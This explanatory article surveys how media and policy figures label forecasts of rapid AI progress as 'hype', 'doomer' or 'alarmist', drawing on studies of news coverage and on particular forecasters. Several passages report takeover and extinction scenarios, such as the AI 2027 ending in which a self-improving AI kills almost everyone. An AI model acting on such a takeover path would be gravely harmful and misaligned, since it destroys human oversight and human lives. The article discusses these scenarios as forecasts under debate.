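# "Hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" as labels for forecasts of rapid AI progress in media and policy

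## What "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" mean, and which forecasts they were applied to

Journalists, opinion writers, investors and officials have applied the words "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist" to forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), especially since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasters expect AI to reach human level within years rather than generations, and many add that it may then do enormous harm. People who use these words usually mean to discount the forecast. Observers dispute whether they chose their targets because the forecasts were weak or because of who was making them, and what effect, if any, the labels had on law and policy.

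On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported the post alongside public support from two of Coxon's former colleagues. Two days later Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, used "doomer" in the headline and wrote of a "much-hyped AI apocalypse" in the last lines. The rest of the article was not hostile. Lichtenberg pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and he asked why this one had spread. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology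 officer, told a defense conference that it was easy to fall into a "doom loop" and dismissed the worry as fear of data centers and fear of change, according to Yang (2026), in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### The three parts of a forecast

Warnings like Coxon's combine up to three assertions. A timeline claim gives a date for some capability, often human-level AI and sometimes superintelligence. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, while superintelligence is better than the best humans at nearly everything. A risk claim gives the likelihood of serious harm once the capability exists. The gravest risk claims concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe on that scale. A policy demand is what the forecaster wants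 governments or companies to do in response.

Coxon combined the first two, writing in a passage printed by The Washington Times (2026) that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, then estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. Coxon's policy demand was harder to find. In the thread he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do. After Coxon appeared on Fox News, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported that he wanted regulation at home and abroad, and a slower pace.

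Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated timing, risk and policy separately in a long essay of January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "more capable than everyone" might arrive in one to two years. Semafor reported that he considered disaster plausible but not inevitable. He asked for export controls on chips sold to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules, which together fall well short of a halt to AI development.

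A person can accept any of these parts and reject the others. Effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, generally agree that future AI will be extremely capable, as TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* explains, but they draw the opposite policy conclusion. Someone else might expect human-level AI to be forty years away and still think it very dangerous. A successful objection to one part therefore doesn't refute the other two, so it matters which part each label is meant to dispute.

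### What critics use each label for

"Hype" is a charge that somebody has exaggerated a claim about AI, usually for money or attention. Critics use it to dispute a forecast's timeline (the capability is not coming, or not so soon) and to question the forecaster's motive. They also apply it to warnings of catastrophe, arguing that a product able to end the world must be very powerful, and that fear can bring in investment or lead to rules that burden competitors. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, mentioned "AI doomerism" and "AGI hype" together and wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". The headline of a Washington Examiner opinion piece on Amodei, *Anthropic Armageddon*, ends with the charge that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla whom TechTarget interviewed, was milder: he thought the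 concern was mostly sincere but also "very self-serving".

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, a detail Constantin (2026) repeats in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. This is a fair answer about his motive, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

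*What is an "AI doomer"?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, defines "doomer" as a label for someone concerned about extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI, and adds that critics of such concerns often use it as an insult. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety community, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "a group signifier" because using it shows which side the speaker is on and places the other person on the opposing side. Since the word describes a person, it can also be applied to anything else that person predicts, including claims unrelated to extinction.

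David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, used "doomer" in two different arguments. In August 2025 he wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reprinted by Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that those narratives had assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes superintelligent, but that the leading models in fact had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. That argument can be checked, and Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Three months later, Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported on his case against a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it, an argument about who paid for the opinion.

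An alarmist is ordinarily someone who spreads more fear than the evidence warrants. The label criticizes both the tone of a warning and the action it is meant to prompt. Political reporters seldom define the term, and near-synonyms serve much the same purpose. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, wrote that Trump had dismissed concerns as "fearmongering", and The Daily Wire preferred "hysteria". In *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), "AI alarmism" and "AI doomerism" refer to the same warnings a few paragraphs apart, so the two labels are easier to distinguish in analysis than in use. Basu quoted a post in which Trump declared that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The post rejects the policy demand but gives no date or probability of its own.

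Calling a warning "alarmist" implies a claim about how likely the danger is, even when the critic states no probability, and critics usually don't argue for that claim. Almost any alarm would be excessive if the chance of extinction within ten years were one in a billion, but it is hard to say what tone would be excessive if the chance were 10 percent.

### From peak oil to p(doom)

The word "doomer" had several meanings before it was applied to AI, which explains some of the confusion. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would start an irreversible decline, used it for members who expected society to collapse. Some of these members prepared for disaster and others were resigned to it. In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan began posting a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who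 had "simply stopped trying". A year later, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that it was too late to avert climatic catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought the word to general readers. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked a similar work by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, for its "doomist framing", which he thought would lead to the same inaction as denial. In *Don't be a doomer*, on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith used the word for pessimists about Covid as well as climate.

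Mann complained that doomers tell people to give up. In the AI debate, most of the people whom critics call doomers are campaigning for governments and companies to do more, sometimes a great deal more, and the critics object to that. The word suggests despair, but AISafety.info notes that real fatalism about AI is uncommon.

The related term "p(doom)", which has a different origin, is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, written in the notation of probability theory. The first known use seems to be a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. Forum members and AI researchers used it for years as shorthand, and partly as a joke, before the press took it up in 2023.

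ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and showed the general public what language models could do. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. On May 30 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton had left Google that same month to speak freely about the danger.

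Journalists often mention the two texts together, but the March letter is mainly a policy demand, while the May statement asserts a risk without giving a date or proposing a particular measure. A person could sign one without accepting the other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed only the statement.

### The range of views behind one word

AISafety.info distinguishes three positions that can get someone called a "doomer". The mildest is that extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent it, which is roughly what the signatories of the May statement believe. The second, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third, that it is inevitable and not worth resisting, has few adherents. Journalists have used the word more broadly.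 Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which someone could believe without expecting anyone to die.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, proposed sorting people by their p(doom) instead. Each example in the table is a figure the person has given publicly.

| Bensinger's term | p(doom) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
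| AGI risk fractionalist | under 2% | Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta: under 0.01% |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% | Geoffrey Hinton: 10–20%; the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% | Dario Amodei: 25%; Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety: 50% |
| AGI-grim | over 80% | Eliezer Yudkowsky: over 95% |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Christiano's 50 percent, from 2023, was the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he put extinction alone at about 20 percent. Hinton adjusted his range to account for other experts' opinions, and his own impression was above 50 percent, which would move him down a row. Hubinger's figure covers one decade, while a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the next hundred years. Their median answer for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human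 control was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent. Some estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, and others do not. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King also objects on practical grounds that accelerationists commonly dismiss the figure as made up, and that explaining the probability theory does not win them over.

Even so, people's estimates of the risk differ widely, and the single word "doomer" hides this. An argument that refutes Yudkowsky's near certainty does not refute an estimate of 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent need not be a pessimist to want precautions, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Policy is a separate question, which is why Bensinger suggested separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI. Amodei's case illustrates the confusion. He warned against "doomerism" in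 his January essay, but by September Trump's allies were presenting him as the face of it, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

### Frames, and two explanations of who got labeled

Communication researchers would call each of these labels part of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. Two articles can agree on every fact and still differ in frame. For Coxon, the problem was a race to superintelligence, the cause was companies that each fear a less responsible rival, and the remedy was to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, saw the problem as data centers and AI weapons, with executives growing rich while the public argues about the apocalypse. According to Basu, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested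 that the alarm itself was the problem, a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. The word "doomer" conveys much of that last frame because it directs attention to the person who is worried rather than to what worries them. A frame need not be dishonest, though, and the forecasters use their own, such as "gambling with our lives".

There are two main hypotheses about why some forecasts attracted the labels and others did not. One, the accuracy account, is that the labels went mainly to forecasts that were poorly supported or proved wrong. If so, the same claim on the same evidence should get the same treatment whoever makes it, the labels should become more common when a predicted date passes without the event and less common when the evidence improves, and critics should mostly argue about capabilities and dates. Sacks's post of August 2025 fits this account.

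According to the identity account, people chose labels mainly by the forecaster's employer, community, funding or politics. If so, matching claims should draw different words depending on the speaker, labels should persist when the evidence changes, and critics should talk about affiliations. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 fits this account. Its author, a political adviser to Trump, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the builders of the movement's network. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. The passages that Curi and Caputo published are about family ties, veganism and the moral standing of shrimp, and none of them addresses whether the forecasts are right. Amodei denies belonging to the movement.

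Single examples cannot settle whether critics applied these labels because of the forecast and its evidence or because of who made it, since each side can collect its own examples. The two explanations are also hard to separate. A forecaster's financial interest is a fact about identity, but a sensible reader may also count it as a reason to doubt the forecast. The people with the boldest forecasts have often belonged to the same few communities, so a critic who objected only to boldness would still label those communities more than others. Useful comparisons hold the claim fixed and change the speaker, or follow one speaker as the evidence changes.

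A rise in the number of labels may also reflect only a larger audience, since far more people then have occasion to call somebody a doomer. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and a similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days. Lichtenberg stressed that this difference in reach is not evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than the earlier ones.

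Both accounts may be partly true, perhaps of different critics or of the same critic at different times. Neither is evidence for or against a given forecast. A critic might call a forecaster a doomer out of political dislike, and the forecast could still be wrong by decades.

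## What counts of news coverage show about tone and labels

In a content analysis, researchers assemble a defined body of text (a corpus), write rules for classifying it, and have people or software apply the rules to every item. This includes items that don't fit the researchers' expectations, which a hand-picked collection of op-eds calling forecasters doomers could leave out. Several teams have analyzed news about AI this way, measuring how often journalists mentioned dangers, which dangers they mentioned, whom they quoted and how excited the language was. None of the teams counted who received which label, so their results can't be used to decide between the accuracy account and the identity account. The results can show how common warnings had become by the time critics were calling them alarmist, and how much of the news was about catastrophe.

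### A baseline from before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found 208 articles with AI as a central topic in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended five months before the release of ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whether the text contained "hype rhetoric", meaning extremely positive or grandiose expectations. Agreement between the coders was generally above 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

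Of the newspaper articles, 46 percent focused mainly on AI's benefits and 37 percent mainly on its drawbacks. Most contained no hype rhetoric, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grand predictions. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and articles that used them tended to criticize them as unrealistic.

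All three papers also used "hype" as a criticism, usually of companies that oversold their products. After 2022, critics extended this complaint to AI forecasts.

The averages do not show the large differences between newspapers and between articles with different sources. The articles missing from each row of the table either balanced costs and benefits or mentioned neither.

| Group of articles | Number | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
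|---|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Only people invested in the AI product cited | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others cited | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others cited, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Sources and tone are clearly correlated, but the table cannot show which comes first, since a reporter planning a critical story will look for critics. "Invested" here includes university researchers describing their own systems, who were about as positive about their work as company spokespeople were. Former employees of technology companies, a group Jacob Coxon joined in 2026, appeared in 32 articles, 56 percent of which stressed costs.

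Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if its language is inflated and the amount of coverage is rising. The year they studied, 2021, did not clearly meet either condition. The number of AI articles had peaked in 2019 and did not surge again until 2023. Their definition covers only optimistic exaggeration. They mention "doomsday hype", another scholar's term for combining very high expectations of AI's capabilities with catastrophic consequences, but leave it to later research. This omission matters little for 2021, when almost nobody in the newspapers they studied was predicting catastrophe, but the same definition applied to 2023 would miss cases where critics call extinction warnings hype.

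### How software finds a "Warning"

The best before-and-after comparison is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The researchers collected articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, for the six months on either side of November 30, 2022. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant pages, 5,846 articles mentioned AI. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention, but the paper's monthly averages rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

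The method relies on semantic frames, which are narrower than what communication researchers call frames. A semantic frame is a stock situation with a set of roles, and linguists have catalogued these in a database called FrameNet. The Warning frame, for example, has roles for a speaker, a message and a topic. The corpus includes the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", which is analyzed because it contains the term AI. A program trained on FrameNet recognizes that "warning" triggers the Warning frame, then marks "artists" as the speaker and the rest of the phrase as the topic. The program found 420,155 frames of all kinds in 49,120 sentences.

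Warnings rose almost 23-fold, from 37 in the first six months to 845 in the second. But the corpus also grew 7.6-fold, from 48,972 frames of all kinds to 371,183. Warnings therefore roughly tripled as a share of all frames, from about 8 in every 10,000 to about 23.

This is good evidence that sentences about AI more often reported a warning, but weak evidence for much else. The warning could be about any subject, and the artists in the example were worried about pictures. A journalist who wrote that critics had dismissed a warning about AI as alarmist would add one to the count, as would a journalist who reported the warning and believed it. The count could also have risen because of events rather than a change in journalists' attitudes. The second period includes the open letter of March 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and it ends the day after the one-sentence statement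 on extinction. A reporter who described any of these accurately would probably have used the word "warn". Ryazanov and colleagues say that they do not establish causes.

The significance test treats each frame as a separate observation, but one open letter can produce dozens of similar sentences on many sites in a week. A threefold rise is probably too large for such repetition to explain away, but the result is less certain than it appears from the published figures.

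Two annotators read 400 sentences that contained a danger-related frame, half from each period, to identify the danger. The first annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the second did so in 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase concerned specific abuses, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 30.5 percent.

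The Catastrophe frame and the frame for killing each kept about the same share of all frames. About 1.9 percent of articles about AI mentioned human-level AI in both periods, but the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100. A person who read the news at random would therefore have met the idea far more often, while a person who read only about AI would not. Someone who complained in mid-2023 that talk of apocalypse was suddenly everywhere could have been right about their own experience but wrong about its share of AI news.

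Ryazanov and colleagues describe the later coverage as "more alarmist", based on the growth in warnings and dangers. Their method does not compare the warnings with the evidence for them, so it shows that coverage expressed more alarm but not whether that alarm was excessive. If cheap text generators really did make fraud easier in 2023, for example, an increase in warnings about fraud was proportionate.

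### How much coverage concerned extinction, and where it appeared

Other studies classified the harms that articles reported, including two from 2025 by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. Both used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to code English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The wider of the two, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The model summarized every negative effect of AI that an article mentioned, then sorted the summaries into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, about half reported harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third reported harms concerning legal matters and rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of these articles, or roughly 1,180, which is just under 3 percent of all the AI articles collected.

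The figure is approximate, because the model did not classify very well. It had an F1 score of 0.60 on a test set that people had already classified. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the true cases, including existential risk.

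A much smaller Swedish study had similar results. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), human coders classified 74 articles published after ChatGPT's release by their main subject. Sixteen were about ethics, ten about regulation and nine about risk. One of the risk articles combined a timeline claim with a risk claim, arguing that ChatGPT was a small step from human-level AI and that this put humanity in danger.

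In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Two years later, however, allies of a Republican president were treating worry about AI as their opponents' cause. The gap is a poor basis for saying that conservatives used to be more worried, because it is only 2.3 percentage points and comes from a weak classifier and a mixture of countries. It does count against the idea that existential risk was a left-wing topic from the start.

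*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the narrower study, covers 12,385 articles reporting negative effects of AI, from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It sorts them with a different and more reliable scheme, which scored 0.90 on the same F1 measure. For the 7,893 American articles, it adds each outlet's political rating from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse of AI by malicious people appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 percent from left-leaning ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 and 25 percent, respectively. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 26 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 37 percent from left-leaning ones.

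Partisan language was common in the first two of those categories. Right-leaning outlets wrote of plans to "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would promote far-right material. The researchers found no such language in coverage of AI safety failures, the category that includes loss of control and extinction, but right-leaning outlets focused on mass harm and left-leaning ones on unreliable products.

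If that is right, the argument over extinction had not yet become partisan in American news by October 2024, and the insults of 2025 and 2026 came later. That would bear on the identity account, under which labels should follow political alignments as they form. But the evidence is thin. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, and paywalls and dead links kept the team from retrieving more than 17.5 percent of the articles it had identified. The model also classified its own summaries of the harms, not the original sentences. A summary of an article that mocks "doomers" might record the risk of extinction but leave out the mockery, which a study of labels needs.

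### Millions of texts and 57 interviews

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the largest corpus, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Software placed each word in a mathematical space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together, and then found directions in the space that correspond to topics. The researchers read the words nearest to each topic and then named it. For example, they gave the name Existential Risk to a Twitter topic whose nearest words include "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". Other topics include Fear, Dystopia and campaigns against existential risk.

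The researchers list the five nearest words for each topic in their published selection, and none of the three labels appears. The labels could still have been common. The method is much better at finding topics than at finding what people call each other, and a label that people attach to many subjects may not dominate any one topic. The Twitter data also end a month before the statement on extinction.

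The interviews are more informative about dismissal. In 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, one of the main disputes was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Participants who discussed the moral side tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom weighed the two. One participant, Sergio, said that when he hears "catastrophic" or other big words, "I switch off completely". He was reacting to the vocabulary, before any question of evidence or speaker arose. Neither the accuracy account nor the identity account describes that reaction well. If it is common, a forecaster could be labelled alarmist just for using dramatic words.

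Sergio also called the idea of AI as a coworker "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. Anthis and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to dismiss either hype or fearmongering can readily call it marketing, because past scandals in Silicon Valley have made that charge easy to believe. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure whether the charge works. They recruited participants from LinkedIn events about AI, so the interviews show how some people in the industry reason but don't measure how many journalists or voters reason the same way.

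### Cautious reporting or an echo of the industry

These results don't fit well with the common complaint that news coverage of AI is generally positive and often takes the industry's claims at face value. Rasmus Nielsen made that argument in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* when he was director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. He cites a 2018 study by the institute, which found that industry products, initiatives or announcements were the starting point for nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found a positive tone and an economic angle.

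Dates explain part of the conflict. Most of Nielsen's evidence predates ChatGPT, as he acknowledges, and the rise in warnings came afterwards. But the articles that Vicsek's team found restrained also predate ChatGPT, so the conflict must have another cause as well.

The results depend heavily on which newspapers are counted. In 2021, benefits dominated in *The Wall Street Journal*, while costs dominated in *The Washington Post*. The *Journal* supplied nearly half of that sample. If the three papers were weighted equally, the overall lead of benefits over costs would shrink from nine percentage points to about two. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded all three papers and all other sites that required a subscription, so their results cover only news that most people can read for free.

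Most of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different things. Nielsen's figures measure where stories and sources come from, while Vicsek's team mainly measured how grand the language was. If an article covers a product launch, quotes the vendor and explains what the product can't do, one researcher will count it as industry-led and another as cautious. In the supposedly cautious sample, 155 of the 208 articles cited somebody from a company. Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions by confusing the average tone of coverage with how that tone is changing. Coverage can be positive on average and still become less so every year. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) lists older studies that found mostly positive coverage over several decades, and others that found a growing critical tone since the mid-2010s.

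After 2022 the two descriptions overlapped more, because some of the most prominent warnings came from the industry. In the before-and-after study, leadership frames, which mostly identify executives and politicians, grew by about 70 percent as a share of all frames. In 18 percent of the Warning frames, the term AI was part of the phrase naming whoever gave the warning, as in "AI researchers warn". When the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement about extinction, a newspaper that reported it was both repeating industry leaders and raising alarm, so different critics could call the same article hype or alarmist.

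João Magalhães and Rik Smit suggest how both findings can be true. They read coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. Their study is interpretive, and the University of Manchester's account of it, *Less hype, more drama*, gives no counts. They concluded that the newspapers had not systematically hyped AI. But journalists in all three countries compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable but its direction as undecided. Magalhães argues that this attitude still served the large technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

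Counts of news coverage can't settle what journalists should have done, because that depends on what journalism is for. A reporter who writes that powerful AI is bound to come has accepted a loose version of the forecasters' timeline claim, without a date anyone could check. The same reporter may still treat a researcher who names a date as an extremist.

The scholars also use loaded language in this dispute. Nielsen refers in passing to "wild claims" about future existential risks and gives no reason for calling them wild.

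### A count that could separate the two accounts

No published count of "doomer", "alarmist" or "hype" by speaker, outlet or year seems to exist, though two studies come close. Horvathova's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, uses close reading of selected articles to identify who presents AI as an existential threat in British news and whose voices are missing, but it does not count labels. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a better model for such a count. Its researchers annotated 10,000 articles by hand to learn how journalists describe AI as an international competition, then wrote search queries and ran them over American news from 2012 to 2020. For each frame, they tracked the dates, the outlets, the authors and the people mentioned.

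The first step in measuring how often AI forecasts are labeled would be to collect articles that report a forecast about AI, whether or not they contain a label, and to treat each report of a forecast as one case. Labeled cases could then be counted as a share of all reported forecasts. Searching for "doomer" year by year would not be enough, because the total would grow with AI's audience and many of the hits would concern climate change or peak oil.

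Coders would then record four things about each case:

- **Date:** which capability the speaker expects, and by when.
- **Probability:** how likely the speaker thinks the harm is, with the event and the period spelled out.
- **Affiliation:** the speaker's employer, financial stake, community and politics at the time.
- **Label:** the exact word, who used it, and whether it was aimed at the timeline, the risk, the policy demand or the person.

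The last item has to distinguish a reporter's own words from quotations, and the use of an insult from discussion of it. Ideally, the coders who judge the forecast would not see the speaker's name, and other coders would record the label without seeing the forecast. Otherwise, a coder who dislikes effective altruists may rate their evidence as weaker. To test the accuracy account, the researchers would also need to rate how well the evidence available at the time supported the forecast. Where the predicted date has passed, they could also record whether the forecast came true.

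With those data, a standard statistical model could estimate how each factor changes the odds of a label:

log-odds of a label = a + b × (boldness) + c × (evidence) + d × (affiliation) + (outlet and month)

Boldness combines the date and the probability. It has its own term because a forecast can be both startling and well supported, and critics may label it because it is startling. If the accuracy account is right, better evidence should sharply reduce the odds of a label (c is well below zero), and affiliation should matter little once the forecasts are alike (d is near zero). If the identity account is right, d should be large even between speakers who made the same forecast on the same evidence. Suppose 100 articles report a university professor's forecast of human-level AI by 2030, and another 100 report the same forecast, equally well supported, from a researcher at Anthropic. If 20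 articles in each group contain a label, affiliation made no visible difference. If 5 articles about the professor's forecast and 35 about the researcher's contain one, affiliation probably made a difference.

If nearly all the boldest forecasts come from the same few organizations, no statistical method can separate the effect of boldness from that of affiliation. Comparing coverage of speakers before and after they change employers would partly solve this, because people who leave a laboratory usually keep the same beliefs. But people who resign publicly also tend to speak more bluntly and to a much larger audience, so coders would have to record tone and reach as well.

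The other obstacle is sample size. The 27-country study found about 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk in almost three years of coverage. If one in ten contained a label, there would be fewer than 120 cases to divide among several kinds of speaker, three labels and dozens of outlets. A useful study would need a far larger corpus, including the subscription newspapers and opinion pages that several of these teams could not or did not collect. It would also need software that recognizes sarcasm, and people to check a good part of the results.

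Even a large d would not prove prejudice, since a financial stake can be a fair reason for doubt. The coders should therefore record a source's financial stake separately from community and politics. If labels tracked financial stakes, critics could say that they were weighing the source's incentives, but that defense would be much harder to make if labels tracked membership in a movement among people with no financial stake.

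## Similar forecasts from different people, and the labels each received

Until someone does such a count, the nearest substitute is to compare what critics called a few people who made roughly the same forecast. A handful of cases can't show how common any label was, and no two forecasters make quite the same claim. But critics often gave a reason for the label, which helps show whether they objected to the forecast or to the forecaster.

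### Human-level AI by about 2030

By the spring of 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in an article that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Todd recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that many people accused the article of buying into hype from AI chief executives. He now thinks his numbers underestimated the pace of progress.

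Todd had no AI model to sell, so his accusers presumably thought him gullible rather than self-interested. This partly supports the accuracy account, since he and the executives received the same label for the same claim. But his accusers also objected to whom he agreed with. They assumed that executives exaggerate and concluded that anyone who shares their view must have been misled, which is a weak inference. Todd argued that four methods of improving AI would all keep working through 2028, and a critic could check this without knowing anything about the executives' motives.

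*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, tells a detailed story of how AI might improve itself to superintelligence during 2027. In one ending the leading company slows down, and in the other it races ahead and an AI kills almost everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had some standing as a forecaster. In 2021 he had described what AI would look like each year until 2026, and *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog, calls that forecast a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

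*AI 2027* drew a large and fairly civil early response. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported almost a million visitors to the project's website within weeks. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and he and his co-author Eli Lifland talked to Lawfare, a site about law and national security. This range of appearances suggests that audiences had not already sorted the forecast by party.

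Most of the objections the authors collected concerned the argument. Steve Newman invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The scenario requires AI to make AI research roughly 250 times faster. If even 5 percent of the work could not be sped up, the whole could become at most 20 times faster. The authors endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that by that stage AI would be better than the best humans at every part of the job, so no slow human part would remain. He conceded that a shortage of computing power could still be a bottleneck.

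Peter Johnson showed that the growth curve in the model behind the dates was so steep that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The authors admitted they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but said they had relied more on a second model with less of this problem. Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15 to 17 percent. The authors answered that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year, so the delay would be a few months at most. Another skeptic, Diego Basch, bet them $100 that AI would not become a superhuman programmer by the end of 2028.

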